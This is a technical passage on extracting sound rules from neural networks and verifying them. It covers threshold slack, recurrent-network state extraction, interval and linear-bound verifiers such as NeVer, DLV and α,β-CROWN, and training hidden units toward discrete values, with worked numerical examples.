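Sometimes no threshold can make up for a lost dependence between hidden units. Let p = tanh(A + B) and q = tanh(−A − B), with an output of tanh(3p + 3q + 1). Since q = −p, the sum inside the output's tanh is always 1, and the output is true on all four inputs. If both units share an activity threshold between 0.85 and 0.96, either unit alone guarantees a true output, but this covers only the two inputs where A and B agree. If the threshold is 0, both units have to be active, which covers only the two inputs where A and B differ. A threshold of 0.5 covers no inputs. A person who noticed that q = −p could replace all these rules with "the output is always true".

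Tracking dependences between hidden units takes work. Twenty units have 190 pairs, and a dependence can involve more than two units.

### Activations that have no level

When "active" and "inactive" have separate thresholds, an activation can fall between them. In Network 1, this never happens with thresholds of ±0.5. With thresholds of ±0.8, n₁ falls between them on six of the eight inputs, with an activation of 0.762 or −0.762, and the only rule left for the output is "if A, B and C are all false, o is false".

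Raising the threshold reduces slack because "active" then guarantees a higher activation, but it widens the gap because fewer activations qualify. A single cut at 0 would leave no gap, but the guaranteed minimum for an active unit would then be only 0.

In the four-row network that computed "a or b", a unit in the gap prevents the calculation from deriving the true rule "if b is true, the output is true". The unit h₁ is always 0.29 or −0.29, so at a threshold of 0.5 it never has a level, and the calculation has to treat it as free. The calculation then subtracts 2 from the output's sum, although the real unit subtracts at most 0.58. Even with h₂'s exact activation, the sum is only −2 + 0.96 + 0.8 = −0.24, so no threshold for h₂ would make the rule derivable.

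### How losses grow from layer to layer

Suppose the output o of Network 1 feeds one more unit, r = tanh(2o − 0.5), and every threshold is 0.5. On the three inputs where o is true, r's real sums are 1.17, 1.17 and 1.50, so r is also true. The rules for n₁ and n₂ cover every case in which those units are active, but the rules for o cover only one of its three true inputs. The rules for r cover none, because an active o guarantees a sum of only 2(0.5) − 0.5 = 0.5, and r needs 0.549 to reach its threshold. Coverage falls from 100% to 33% to 0% in two steps, although every real activation was well away from its threshold. Setting the hidden threshold to 0.7 and o's threshold to 0.53 would restore coverage of all three inputs.

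In wider networks, gaps in the lower rules also add up. Suppose a unit needs three lower units to be active, and the rules for each miss 10% of the relevant inputs. If the misses are independent, 73% of the inputs are still covered. If a unit one layer further up needs three such units, coverage falls to 39%, even when the upper layers add no losses of their own. It would instead be 90% if the misses of all nine lower units coincided, and 10% if they never overlapped. The coverage figures for each layer are not enough to determine which case applies.

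### Odense's three kinds of error

Odense divides the errors of rule extraction into compression error, complexity error and structural error. Compression error is the loss from discretising activations and does not arise in binary networks. Complexity error comes from limiting how complicated the rules may be. Structural error comes from the algorithm, which may search only some kinds of rule or fail to find the best one.

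Slack and gaps are both compression error. The lost dependence is harder to classify. It is structural in that the algorithm treats units separately, but finer levels also reduce it, because a rule can then give n₂ a level instead of leaving it free. Network 1 has no complexity error unless someone limits the complexity of the rules. If rules could have only one condition, "if B is false, o is false" would remain and cover four of the five false outputs, but there would be no rule for a true output.

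Two short rules describe every true output of Network 1, so complexity error doesn't explain why the calculation misses both. Odense regards complexity error as the most interesting kind because it is a property of the network, whereas the others depend on the chosen representation and algorithm. That is a good reason to study it, even though it isn't the cause here.

#### What finer partitions can achieve

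Odense also proves that compression error can be made arbitrarily small. For any ε > 0, a continuous feedforward network has a partition of its activations that yields rules with fidelity above 1 − ε.

The proof divides each unit's range into intervals, and each combination of intervals forms a box. Each box gets one rule, which predicts the output level that fills most of it. The rule is exact unless the boundary between two output levels passes through the box, in which case it is wrong on one side. As the boxes shrink, those on the boundary take up less of the total volume, so the error shrinks too. Repeating this from the lowest layer upwards gives the result for the whole network.

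In his example of a box on the boundary, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, with weights of 1 and −1, and an output unit that gives zero for negative sums. The output's levels are split at 0.1. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.9 give an output of 0, and inputs of 1 and 0.7 give 0.3, but both pairs lie in the box where the first input is above 0.6 and the second is above 0.5. The output is at most 0.1 in 60% of that box, so the majority rule predicts the lower level and is wrong in the other 40%.

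A sound method can't give this box a rule, so it avoids a possible error but always loses coverage. The theorem is still useful because the worst-case bound for a single unit is exact over a box, and every box the boundary doesn't pass through gets a rule. If we cut both inputs into ten equal intervals, the boundary passes through 9 of the 100 boxes. With 100 intervals each, it passes through 90 of 10,000. Coverage by volume rises from 91% to 99.1%, but this takes 100 times as many boxes. With ten inputs, ten intervals each would make 10 billion boxes.

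Volume can also be a misleading measure. If most real inputs lie near the boundary, a region with 99.1% of the volume may contain far fewer than 99.1% of those inputs.

### Recurrent networks and Kolen's objection

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and its hidden activations after each symbol feed into the next step. Researchers often describe such a network by a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state for each current state and symbol. To extract one, they divide the space of hidden activations into regions, treat each region as a state and record the moves between them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that cutting each unit's range separately makes the number of regions grow exponentially with the number of units.

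The simplest scheme turns each activation into 0 or 1. In an example from a 2017 evaluation, activations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 1, 0 and 0. With 20 units, this scheme already gives 1,048,576 possible regions. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), coarser discretisation tends to put sequences that the network should tell apart into one state.

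Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extracted machine can reflect the partition more than the network. He ran a network of three hidden units from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points first fell on both sides of the line that decides the output at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole area that the network visits. In a network like this, the points in any region, however small, eventually move apart. The extracted machine then has a state with several possible successors, although the network is deterministic.

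His other example is a point moving round a circle at a steady speed. An observer records at regular intervals whether the point is on the right or the left. At six observations per turn, the record repeats rrrlll. Other speeds give longer or shorter runs, but the runs of r and l always have nearly equal lengths. The records for all speeds together form a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because comparing the run lengths requires counting without limit. A context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description, is enough. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, the same motion produces rrccll, and matching three runs requires a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still.

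The circle example is a weaker argument against extraction than it looks, because its complicated languages come from pooling points with many different speeds. A single point with a fixed speed produces only a few kinds of run. The diverging network example is a stronger argument, since trained networks can behave the same way.

The main theoretical reply is Casey's proof, in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996), that a network robustly performing a finite-state computation must organise its activations to mimic the states of the smallest deterministic machine for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that robustness makes the states occupy separate regions of nonzero volume, so a fine enough partition will recover the machine. But the theorem helps only once someone has established that the network is performing such a computation.

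In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) start with two regions of the network's activation space, one where the network accepts the sequence read so far and one where it rejects it. They split any region where the same symbol takes different points to different regions, then repeat the process. At every stage, the regions are the states of a machine that includes each move some point in a region can make. They prove that if the splitting reaches a stage where each symbol leads from each region to only one region, the machine matches the network exactly on every sequence, because its state is always the region that contains the network's activations.

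They could carry this out only approximately, on a grid of points. So they used two grids and compared the sizes of the largest machines, on the view that a real finite-state machine should stop growing as the grid becomes finer. Their networks had two hidden units and learned seven small languages that Tomita had devised in 1982. Some of the results were:

| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest machine for the task |
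|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Language 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Language 4, early in training | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| Language 4, later in training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Language 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |

After 371 rounds of training, the network for language 4 classified all its examples correctly, but the analysis produced a machine with 2,564 states. One more round of training moved the weights by only 0.004, and the analysis then produced the four-state machine. The network for language 5 supports Kolen's point, since the same weights gave 21 states on one grid and seven on the other. Blair and Pollack call the comparison strong empirical evidence, not a proof.

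Their unfinished machines are the most useful answer to Kolen's objection for anyone who wants sound rules. The network for language 2 never settled into a finite-state machine, even after 10,000 rounds. But the second machine in its series showed that the network rejects every sequence ending in 1, and the third showed that it rejects every sequence ending in 110 and accepts any number of repetitions of 10. Such conclusions hold for any partition, provided the machine includes every possible move. Changing the partition changes which facts can be proved. Kolen's objection applies to the further claim that the network is a finite-state machine.

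Later methods depend less on a partition chosen in advance. The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) starts with a single region and adds another at each refinement. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extracted faithful automata from networks trained on each of Tomita's languages. Even so, a network may not store an automaton's states. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) tests whether trained networks reflect a coarser grouping of the minimal automaton's states.

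### Measuring coverage and tracing a miss

One can measure coverage by running the network on a set of inputs, grouping them by the network's output and counting how many in each group meet the conditions of at least one rule. If there are too many inputs to run them all, a random sample gives an estimate. If rules cover 600 of 1,000 sampled inputs whose output is true, the estimated coverage for true outputs is 60%, give or take about three percentage points. The groups need separate figures because an overall figure can hide differences between them. Network 1 at 0.5, for example, has an overall coverage of 75%, but its coverage is 33% for true outputs and 100% for false ones.

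An uncovered input is a place to start looking for the cause. The following checks take it from the bottom of the network to the top:

1. Run the network on the input and write down each hidden activation and its level. An important unit with no level points to a gap.
2. For each unit that does have a level, check whether some rule derives that level from the inputs. If none does, the loss happened further down.
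3. Put the real activations into the output's sum one at a time. Where the guarantee rises sharply, that unit is responsible for much of the loss.
4. For each free unit responsible for a loss, find its lowest activation over all the inputs that the rule would cover. If that is well above −1, the rest of the rule's conditions restrict the unit, and the calculation has ignored it.
5. If the guarantee was high enough all along, the search or a limit on the rules' length left the rule out.

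For the input where A and B are true and C is false, neither hidden unit is in a gap, and the lower rules derive both levels. Replacing n₁'s level with its real activation raises the guarantee from 0.2 to 0.72. Doing the same for n₂ instead raises it to 0.68, and n₂'s activation is never lower than it is here when A and B are true. The input is therefore missed because of both slack and a dependence, and fixing either would recover it.

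Real activations from one input can help diagnose why a rule was missed, but they don't prove the rule, and some rules that seem to have been missed are false. For example, "If B is true, o is true" would cover the same input, but it is false because the output's sum is −1.85 when only B is true.

### When no rule applies

If a sound rule set has no rule for an input, the extraction has not proved whether the network's output is true or false. Network 1 at 0.5 has two such inputs, and its output is true for both. Its rules for a false output happen to cover every false case, so someone who knew that could safely infer "true" from the absence of a rule. In general, not finding a rule for one output proves the opposite only if the rules for that output are complete.

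Odense gives an extreme example of the default's effect in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of network whose units turn on with a certain probability. One hidden unit receives the same large positive weight from each of its inputs, which are 0 or 1. An existing algorithm extracts the rule that the unit is on exactly when all the inputs are on. With ten inputs, the rule is practically always right when all ten are on. But it treats the remaining 1,023 combinations as "off", and the unit is almost certain to be on for 1,022 of them. The confidence that the algorithm assigns to this rule grows with the weight and can be made arbitrarily high.

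A rule whose conditions are never met is useless, but an error measure that counts only false predictions would give it a perfect score. Odense understandably reads rules in both directions to avoid this. Reporting coverage alongside soundness also avoids it, without treating missing proofs as predictions.

The absence of a rule can still be evidence, and its strength can be calculated. Let p be the share of inputs with a true output and c the coverage of those inputs, and suppose that there are no rules for a false output. Among the inputs to which no rule applies, the share with a true output is

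$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

If a network reports a fault on 10% of its inputs and the rules cover 60% of those, the network reports a fault on 4.3% of the inputs that no rule covers. Defaulting to "no fault" on uncovered inputs would agree with the network 96% of the time but miss 40% of the faults it reports. If the network reported a fault on half of all inputs, the 4.3% would rise to 29%. These figures hold only while new inputs resemble the ones used to measure the coverage.

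It is safer to let the rules return true, false or undecided. Running the network on an undecided input determines the output but does not explain it. If a hidden unit is undecided, the rules for the layers above must allow it to take any of its possible values.

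## Using finer ranges to recover missed results

Rule extraction missed two true rules in Network 1, mainly because an active unit was only guaranteed an activation of at least 0.5 and the calculation let a free unit fall to −1. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds, so they can recover such rules. The simplest way to get them is to give every hidden unit more levels, but this soon takes too much computation. It is usually better to work out the ranges for one rule at a time, or to narrow them only after a proof has failed.

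### The cost of more levels on every unit

With k levels on each of m hidden units, there are $k^m$ combinations of levels. For 20 units, the numbers grow like this:

| Levels per unit | Combinations | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 4 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| 8 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |

If each hidden unit has four levels instead of two, the number of combinations is squared, and if it has eight, the number is cubed. Many combinations may not occur for any input, and a search can prune others, but neither is guaranteed to save much.

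Most of the extra precision is also unnecessary. If we cut the hidden ranges of Network 1 into four levels of equal width, the top level starts at 0.5, so the guaranteed sum for the missing rule "if A and B are true, o is true" stays at 0.2. With eight levels, the top level starts at 0.75. When A and B are true, n₁ has an activation of 0.762, which falls in this level, so the guaranteed sum becomes 2(0.75) − 2 + 1.2 = 0.7, enough to prove the rule. Of the seven cuts on n₁, only the one at 0.75 contributed to this proof, and it would have been enough by itself.

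### Ranges passed forwards and backwards

Thrun's 1995 method, validity interval analysis, has no fixed levels and computes new ranges for each rule it tests. The rule's conditions set the ranges of the inputs, and every other unit starts with its full range. The analysis then assumes the opposite of the rule's conclusion, for example that the output is below 0.5, and narrows the ranges step by step, removing only activations that are incompatible with the other ranges. If a range becomes empty, no input can meet the rule's conditions and still give the opposite output, which proves the rule.

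The narrowing has two phases, which the analysis repeats for each layer of weights:

1. In the forward phase, it finds the lowest and highest weighted sums that each unit can receive, given the current ranges. Applying the activation function to these gives limits on the unit's activation, and any limit that is tighter than the current one replaces it.
2. In the backward phase, it uses a unit's range to limit the units that feed it. If the output is below 0.5, for instance, its weighted sum is below 0.549, which may rule out some hidden activations.

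Both phases use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. It applies here because the inverse of the activation function turns a range of activations into a range of weighted sums, and everything else within one layer of weights is linear.

The forward phase alone recovers the missing rules of Network 1. If A and B are true, n₁ is exactly 0.762, and n₂ = tanh(C) is at least −0.762 whatever the value of C. The output's sum is therefore at least 1.2, which contradicts the assumption that it is below 0.549. The slack within the level disappears because the range of n₁ now comes from the rule's conditions. The dependence between the units no longer matters because the calculation uses the fact that B is true to find the range of n₂.

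The backward phase can handle harder cases. In the network with p = tanh(A + B), q = tanh(−A − B) and an output of tanh(3p + 3q + 1), the output is always true because q = −p, but no activity threshold was enough to prove this. Let A and B be anywhere between −1 and 1, so that p and q both start with ranges from −0.964 to 0.964. If the output were below 0.5, then 3p + 3q + 1 would be below 0.549, which means

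$$p + q < -0.150$$

Since q is at least −0.964, p must be below 0.814, and the same argument puts q below 0.814 too. The upper limit on q also sets a lower limit on A + B, and therefore on p. The next forward phase raises the lower ends of both ranges to −0.814. Each further round moves both ends of each range inward by another 0.150. In the seventh round, p would have to be below −0.088 and at least −0.063, which is impossible, so the output is true for every input.

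The proof works because the linear programme for the lower layer applies the constraints from p and q to the same inputs. However, the analysis treats each layer of weights separately. Thrun notes that this makes the ranges wider than necessary and can prevent the analysis from detecting correct rules. He considers analysing several layers together by non-linear optimisation, but warns that efficient techniques of this kind might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately.

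#### Growing and splitting boxes

The analysis tests rules, so they have to be generated another way. For the robot arm, Thrun started from single joint positions and gradually enlarged each one into a box, keeping an enlargement only if he could prove that the output stayed the same. From one position, he obtained the rule that the arm is safe if its second joint angle is at most 90.5° and its third is at most 27.3°. The arm has five joints, so the original box had ten limits, and the analysis showed that eight of them were unnecessary. This rule covers 17.1% of the space of joint positions.

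The boxes had to be much smaller near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. The first ten rules each covered 9.79% of the space on average, but the average over the first 10,000 rules was 0.335%. The paper states that 11 rules are enough, on average, to cover more than half the space, but its table shows only 47.8% coverage after 100 rules. The table is probably more reliable because it gives the whole progression.

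Thrun also describes a search in the other direction. It starts with rules as general as "every position is safe", tries to prove them, and splits the box of any rule it cannot prove into smaller boxes. The ranges therefore become finer where the proof requires it, and current verification programs use much the same idea.

### A staircase that narrows after false alarms

A program can also start with coarse levels and refine them only when they cause problems, as Pulina and Tacchella did in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). Their network predicts one coordinate of the tip of an industrial robot arm from its six joint angles. Its three hidden units use the logistic activation function σ, and its output is a weighted sum with no final activation. They wanted to prove that the prediction stays within given limits for every permitted combination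 of angles.

Their method replaces the curve of the logistic function with a staircase of ranges. It divides the possible weighted sums into steps of width p. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so the activation can rise by at most p/4 within a step:

$$0 \le \sigma(x + p) - \sigma(x) \le \frac{p}{4}$$

With p = 0.5, the staircase gives an activation between 0.5 and 0.625 for sums between 0 and 0.5. The real maximum is 0.622, so this range is only slightly too wide. Further from 0, where the curve is nearly flat, the fixed height of p/4 makes the range much wider than it needs to be. For sums between 3 and 3.5, the staircase allows activations from 0.875 to 1, although the real ones lie between 0.953 and 0.971. The ranges always contain the real activation, so a proof for the staircase network also holds for the original.

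The program, NeVer, repeats the following steps:

1. Build the staircase network and have a constraint solver search for inputs that take its output outside the limits.
2. If there are none, report that the network is safe.
3. If the solver finds some, run the original network at the midpoint of the input ranges it returns. If the real output is also outside the limits, report that the network is unsafe.
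4. Otherwise treat the result as a false alarm, divide p by 1.1 and start again.

The training positions all lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. NeVer found a real violation of those limits in 1.95 seconds. It needed one attempt and 0.79 seconds to prove that the prediction always stays within ±0.6. The tightest limits it proved were ±0.575, after 11 attempts and 6.16 seconds, during which it narrowed the steps from 0.5 to about 0.19. At ±0.55 it found a real violation, so the proved limits were close to the best possible for this network. They were still 64% wider than the ±0.35 that Pulina and Tacchella wanted, even though the network's average prediction error was about 0.024 metres.

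They also measured what happens if the steps are narrow from the start, using limits of ±0.65, which the widest steps can already prove:

| Step width p | Variables for the solver | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 seconds (27 hours) |

The description of the network grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the solver must handle combinations of steps. Making the steps ten times narrower on three units can multiply the number of combinations by 1,000. The first such narrowing increased the solving time by a factor of about 230, and the second by about 3,200. Starting with coarse levels is therefore sensible, even for such a small network.

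When a false alarm shows that the levels are too coarse, NeVer narrows every step on every unit, including steps that had nothing to do with the alarm. Pulina and Tacchella acknowledge this by describing their refinement as triggered by the counterexample rather than guided by it, as in the better-known scheme.

They also used false alarms as training data. They added each one with the original network's output, then retrained, and could prove limits of ±0.45 for the new network. When they used the correct position from a simulator instead, two additions were enough to prove limits of ±0.355. Randomly chosen additions helped less. Retraining is useful to someone who can change the network, but it does not recover missed facts about the old one. They also report that it sometimes loses limits they could prove before.

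### Searching a finite set of changes

Another way to discretise hidden activations is to test selected points and ignore the values between them. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) does this with a tool called DLV. For a given image, DLV tries to determine whether small changes to a layer's activations can change the class the network assigns.

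The method first picks the units whose activations are furthest from the layer's average. It varies each of these activations up and down in fixed steps, within a limit, and searches the resulting grid for a point that the network classifies differently. If it finds one in a hidden layer, it looks for an image that would produce those activations and discards the point if no such image exists. If it finds no change of class, it moves to the next layer, where the steps should be at least as fine, and continues until it reaches the output.

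The guarantee depends on the steps being minimal. Huang and colleagues call a step minimal if every point within it has the same class as one of its two ends. If all steps are minimal, an exhaustive search of the grid finds a misclassification whenever there is one. Minimality is a reasonable assumption for image pixels, which take only whole values from 0 to 255, although searching every combination of pixel values would be impossible in practice. For hidden layers, Huang and colleagues concede that deciding whether the steps are minimal is generally intractable.

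A small example from the DLV paper shows how a coarse grid can miss a change of class. A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units had learned to separate points above a curve from points below it. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), DLV tested a grid of nine points, one unit apart. The network gave all nine the same class, although the curve passed through the region between them. DLV detected the change of class only after moving to the first hidden layer, where its steps corresponded to a finer and differently shaped grid of inputs.

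The grids were very coarse for larger networks. In the experiments on handwritten digits, DLV allowed each chosen activation to move by at most 1, in steps of 1, so it tested only three values for each unit. With 150 units, that still gives about 4 × 10⁷¹ combinations. DLV therefore divides the units into small groups and works through one group at a time. This is valid only under a second assumption, that the groups act independently, and there is little reason to expect a trained network to satisfy it.

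These shortcuts let DLV run on networks far too large for the other methods of the time. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights and biases. By changing 6,346 activations in the second layer, DLV found an altered image of a street sign that VGG16 labelled a "bird house". It classified another sign as safe after searching 20,000 activations, or 0.6% of that layer. The misclassification is conclusive because anyone can confirm it by running the network on the altered image. The safety result is much weaker because it covers only a small part of the layer and relies on both assumptions.

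#### "Sound" and "complete" the other way round

Huang and colleagues describe their layer-by-layer analysis as sound, and as complete under the minimality assumption. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the original DLV as always complete, and as sound under the minimality assumption. The descriptions agree about what DLV can do, although they look contradictory.

DLV is complete in the survey's sense because it always gives an answer and provides an example of each violation it reports. It may not be sound, because the class can change between its test points, making a "holds" answer wrong. Huang and colleagues treat DLV as a search for misclassifications, so they count a missed misclassification as a failure of completeness. The survey's terms are more useful for rule extraction, since a rule depends on "holds" answers being trustworthy.

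Later work showed how to justify the assumption. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, is enough to guarantee minimality. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6 at two neighbouring test points 0.1 apart, and this lead can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. Every point between them is within 0.05 of one of them, so the lead can fall by at most 0.5 and the class cannot change. Each test point therefore covers a range around it, and the search relies on a worst-case calculation.

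### Linear bounds and case splits

Most current verifiers describe hidden units with linear functions of the inputs instead of a separate range for each unit. The easiest example is a ReLU unit, which outputs its weighted sum x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) describes an exact and an approximate method for handling ReLU units.

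The exact method splits the possible inputs into two sets whenever a unit's sum could have either sign. In one set the unit outputs 0, and in the other it outputs x. Nothing is lost, but each undecided unit can double the number of sets, so 20 of them can produce 1,048,576. The approximate method keeps a single set and encloses the unit's activation h in a triangle. If x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the three sides of the triangle are

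$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge x, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}$$

Antal and colleagues note that the approximate method loses completeness, though the triangle is the tightest possible enclosure of this kind for a single ReLU unit.

#### One bound worked out

Suppose a network has an input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ that both compute ReLU(x), and an output y = h₁ − h₂, which is always 0. Separate ranges give only 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1, so the worst case pairs h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1 and the guarantee is y ≥ −1.

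For linear bounds, we need a line below h₁ and a line above h₂. The line x/2 lies below ReLU(x) everywhere, and the top side of the triangle gives h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Therefore

$$y \;\ge\; \frac{x}{2} - \frac{x+1}{2} \;=\; -\frac{1}{2}$$

The bound improves because both lines are functions of the same x, so the terms in x cancel. Separate ranges keep only two numbers for each unit, so there are no terms in x to cancel. A linear bound therefore preserves some of the dependence between hidden units.

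The guarantee depends on the line's slope. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(x), but α = 0 and α = 1 both give a guarantee of −1, no better than separate ranges. Some verifiers therefore search for the slopes that give the best guarantee.

Splitting the problem into two cases, negative x and positive x, removes the remaining error of one half. Both units output 0 when x is negative and x when it is positive, so the guarantee is exactly 0 in each case. In verification, this combination of bounds and splits is called "branch and bound". A verifier first tries to prove the whole problem with a bound that is quick to compute. If that fails, it splits the problem and treats each part the same way.

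#### The same idea with tanh

According to Antal and colleagues, exact methods are typically restricted to activation functions made of straight pieces, because the corresponding problem for functions such as tanh is undecidable in most cases. But linear bounds also work for curves, and the network with q = −p shows how much they can improve on separate ranges. Let s = A + B, which lies between −2 and 2. Without any splits, separate ranges guarantee only that the output sum is at least −4.78. Linear bounds raise this minimum to about −0.2, which is still below the required 0.549, so both methods need splits.

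Suppose that s lies in a piece from a to b. Separate ranges pair the lowest p with the lowest q, so they guarantee

$$1 - 3\,(\tanh b - \tanh a)$$

This reaches 0.549 only if tanh rises by at most 0.150 within the piece. Tanh rises by 1.928 over the whole range, so the proof needs at least 13 pieces.

With linear bounds, three pieces are enough: −2 to −1, −1 to 1, and 1 to 2. In the middle piece, tanh(s) is always within 0.06 of 0.82s, so p is at least 0.82s − 0.06 and q is at least −0.82s − 0.06. The terms in s cancel again, so the output sum is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. In the outer pieces, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.87. With more inputs, linear bounds can reduce the number of pieces far more, because the numbers of pieces for each input multiply.

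### What current verifiers achieve

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest in which programs try to prove or refute properties of networks within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%. It combines optimised linear bounds with case splits and runs on graphics processors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines several kinds of bound with case splits. Its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write the program over two months.

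Two simpler entries give some idea of what each ingredient contributes:

| Program | Bounds | Case splits | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear, optimised | Yes | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Linear and others | Yes | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| SuperSimple | Linear, optimised | No | 544 | 1,007 |
| Agate | Separate ranges | Yes, on the inputs | 254 | None credited |

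SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. This suggests that case splits matter much more for proofs than for refutations, which is plausible because one bad input is enough to refute a property. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in only 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. Among modern tools, Agate's method is the most similar to the separate ranges in earlier sections, but Agate was unfinished and had a serious bug in its counterexamples, so its low score is only weak evidence against the method.

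α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025. Its developers added a technique called Clip-and-Verify that year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The technique discards parts of the input space where the property is already certain, then tightens the bounds on the hidden units for what remains. This cut the total running time by more than half for one family of control problems. As in Thrun's backward phase, an assumption about the output narrows the ranges in earlier layers.

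Other successful programs use different shapes to preserve the dependence between activations. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, uses zonotopes. In a zonotope, each activation is a linear expression in shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. A variable that appears in two activations can cancel, as x did above.

None of this removes exponential growth in the worst case. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses networks rewritten to have more ReLU units of undecided sign, which makes them harder to verify without changing their outputs. For another benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It ran out of time on 2,994 problems overall, and on 14% of the problems from the worst network. So even for networks designed with verification in mind, some true properties may not be provable in a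 reasonable time.

Even if a method is sound on paper, a bug in the program can make a finished proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Both counts are small next to the thousands of problems solved.

Network size is also a poor guide to how useful these verifiers would be for extracting rules. The competition includes VGG16, whereas Pulina and Tacchella's network had three hidden units, but many of the image problems concern only tiny changes to a single picture. An extracted rule usually leaves several inputs free and so covers a much larger region. The competition's control problems that require a property to hold for every state of a system are probably the closest match, but their networks have only two to six inputs and between about 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Current verifiers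 could certainly replace the linear programming in Thrun's method and prove rules over larger boxes than he could, but broad rules about networks with many inputs are likely to remain difficult to prove.

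## Training networks whose hidden units take few values

The calculations so far had to allow for any activation within a level, because ordinary training does not restrict activations to particular values. A network can instead be trained so that its hidden units take only a few values, or very nearly so. If a unit can output only −1 or 1, "active" means exactly 1, and variation within the level no longer loosens the bound. Methods range from mildly pushing activations towards a few values during training to using units that output a single bit. The strict methods make exact proofs possible but usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Those proofs hold for the discrete network, which may behave differently from the continuous network it replaces.

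### Spreading activations apart

The mildest method leaves the units continuous and changes only what training rewards. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, adds a second term to the usual training error E:

$$E' = \alpha E + \beta E_2, \qquad E_2 = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_p \sum_q \sum_k \left(a_k^p - a_k^q\right)^2$$

Here $a_k^p$ is the activation of hidden unit k for training example p, and α and β are positive and add up to 1. The sum runs over all pairs of examples, and it is large when different examples produce very different activations. Each unit's contribution to the sum is proportional to the variance of its activations. Huynh's units use the logistic function, so the variance is greatest when half the examples give an activation near 0 and the other half near 1.

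After training, Huynh groups the activations into intervals, as the methods that place levels afterwards do, and extracts rules with C4.5. These are averages over 100 runs:

| Data set | Rules, usual training | Rules, extra term | Accuracy, usual training | Accuracy, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70.1 | 41.7 | 85.17% | 85.51% |
| Yeast proteins | 90.5 | 74.9 | 51.88% | 51.95% |
| Nursery applications | 191.7 | 136.8 | 87.89% | 87.45% |
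| DNA splicing | 567.4 | 267.8 | 91.97% | 90.36% |

On a fifth data set, of image segments, accuracy fell as β rose, and Huynh left it out of the comparison. The other four did need fewer rules, but 268 rules are still a lot to read. The extra term rewards spread only on average, so some activations can stay in the middle of the range, and an untried input can produce new ones there. The resulting rules therefore need the same worst-case calculation as before.

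### Doubling the weights until units saturate

Bader and colleagues pushed tanh units much harder towards two values, using the repeated weight doubling described earlier. This let them treat the units as threshold units, for which unit-by-unit extraction is complete.

Network 1 shows why this helps. One doubling of its weights and biases gives

$$n_1 = \tanh(2A + 2B - 2), \quad n_2 = \tanh(2B + 2C - 2), \quad o = \tanh(4n_1 + 4n_2 + 2.4)$$

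After the doubling, the network still outputs true for the same three inputs. The range of hidden thresholds that let the worst-case calculation cover all three widens from about 0.675–0.761 to about 0.54–0.96, because an active n₁ now reaches 0.964 instead of 0.762 and the output's bias has also doubled.

Treating such units as exactly −1 or 1 introduces a small error. If every hidden activation is within δ of −1 or 1, the output's real sum differs from the calculated one by at most

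$$\delta \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the doubled network, δ is 0.036 and the output's weights total 8, so replacing the hidden activations with −1 and 1 changes the output's sum by at most 0.29. The sums calculated with −1 and 1 are 10.4, 2.4 and −5.6, all much further than 0.29 from the required 0.549. Rules extracted as if the units were binary therefore hold for the doubled network on every input. Bader and colleagues reported no such check, but it would be easy to add.

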